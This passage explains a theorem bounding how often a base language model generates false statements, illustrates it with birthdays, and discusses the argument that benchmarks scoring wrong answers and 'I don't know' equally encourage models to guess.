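Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a theorem with an actual rate in it. It concerns a *base model*, which has learned to imitate the distribution of its training text but has had no further training. Divide plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and suppose the training text contains only valid statements. Now use the model to judge statements, by accepting each one to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Test this judge on an equal mix of training statements and random errors, and call its error rate $\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}$. The rate at which the model itself generates errors satisfies

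$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and their total probability under the training distribution.

The bound comes from adding up the probability that the model gives to errors. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the errors, the model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates these errors at a rate of at least $q$. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up a fraction $r$ of the training text. A calibrated model gives rejected statements a total probability of $r$. The valid ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, and the rest goes to errors. The two parts add up to at least $q+r-|V|/|E|$, where $q+r$ is twice the judge's error rate.

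Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003. If the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, a calibrated model must generate errors almost 20 percent of the time. The new theorem extends an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala, which gives the rule of thumb that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays. The share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how often new text will mention a fact that is absent from the training text.

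*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework counts as a fact anything the source of documents could contain, and nothing else. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it stated a truth that is missing from Wikipedia, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues accurately cite Kalai and Vempala's theorem as a bound for calibrated models, and they call their own result more general. Their result covers more models, but its conclusion is much weaker because it gives no error rate on the questions people ask.

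The statistical theorem does not make hallucination inevitable either. A model makes no errors if it always answers "I don't know" or only repeats correct training text. The bound does not rule out such models because they are bad at imitating the full distribution of text. Further training can therefore make a model less calibrated and more likely to answer "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after such training because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that is 30 percent sure then earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer cost a point, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and abstaining would be better. They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks along these lines. This explanation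 is plausible but separate from the theorem, and developers can test it by training models under the new scoring and counting how often the models still make things up.
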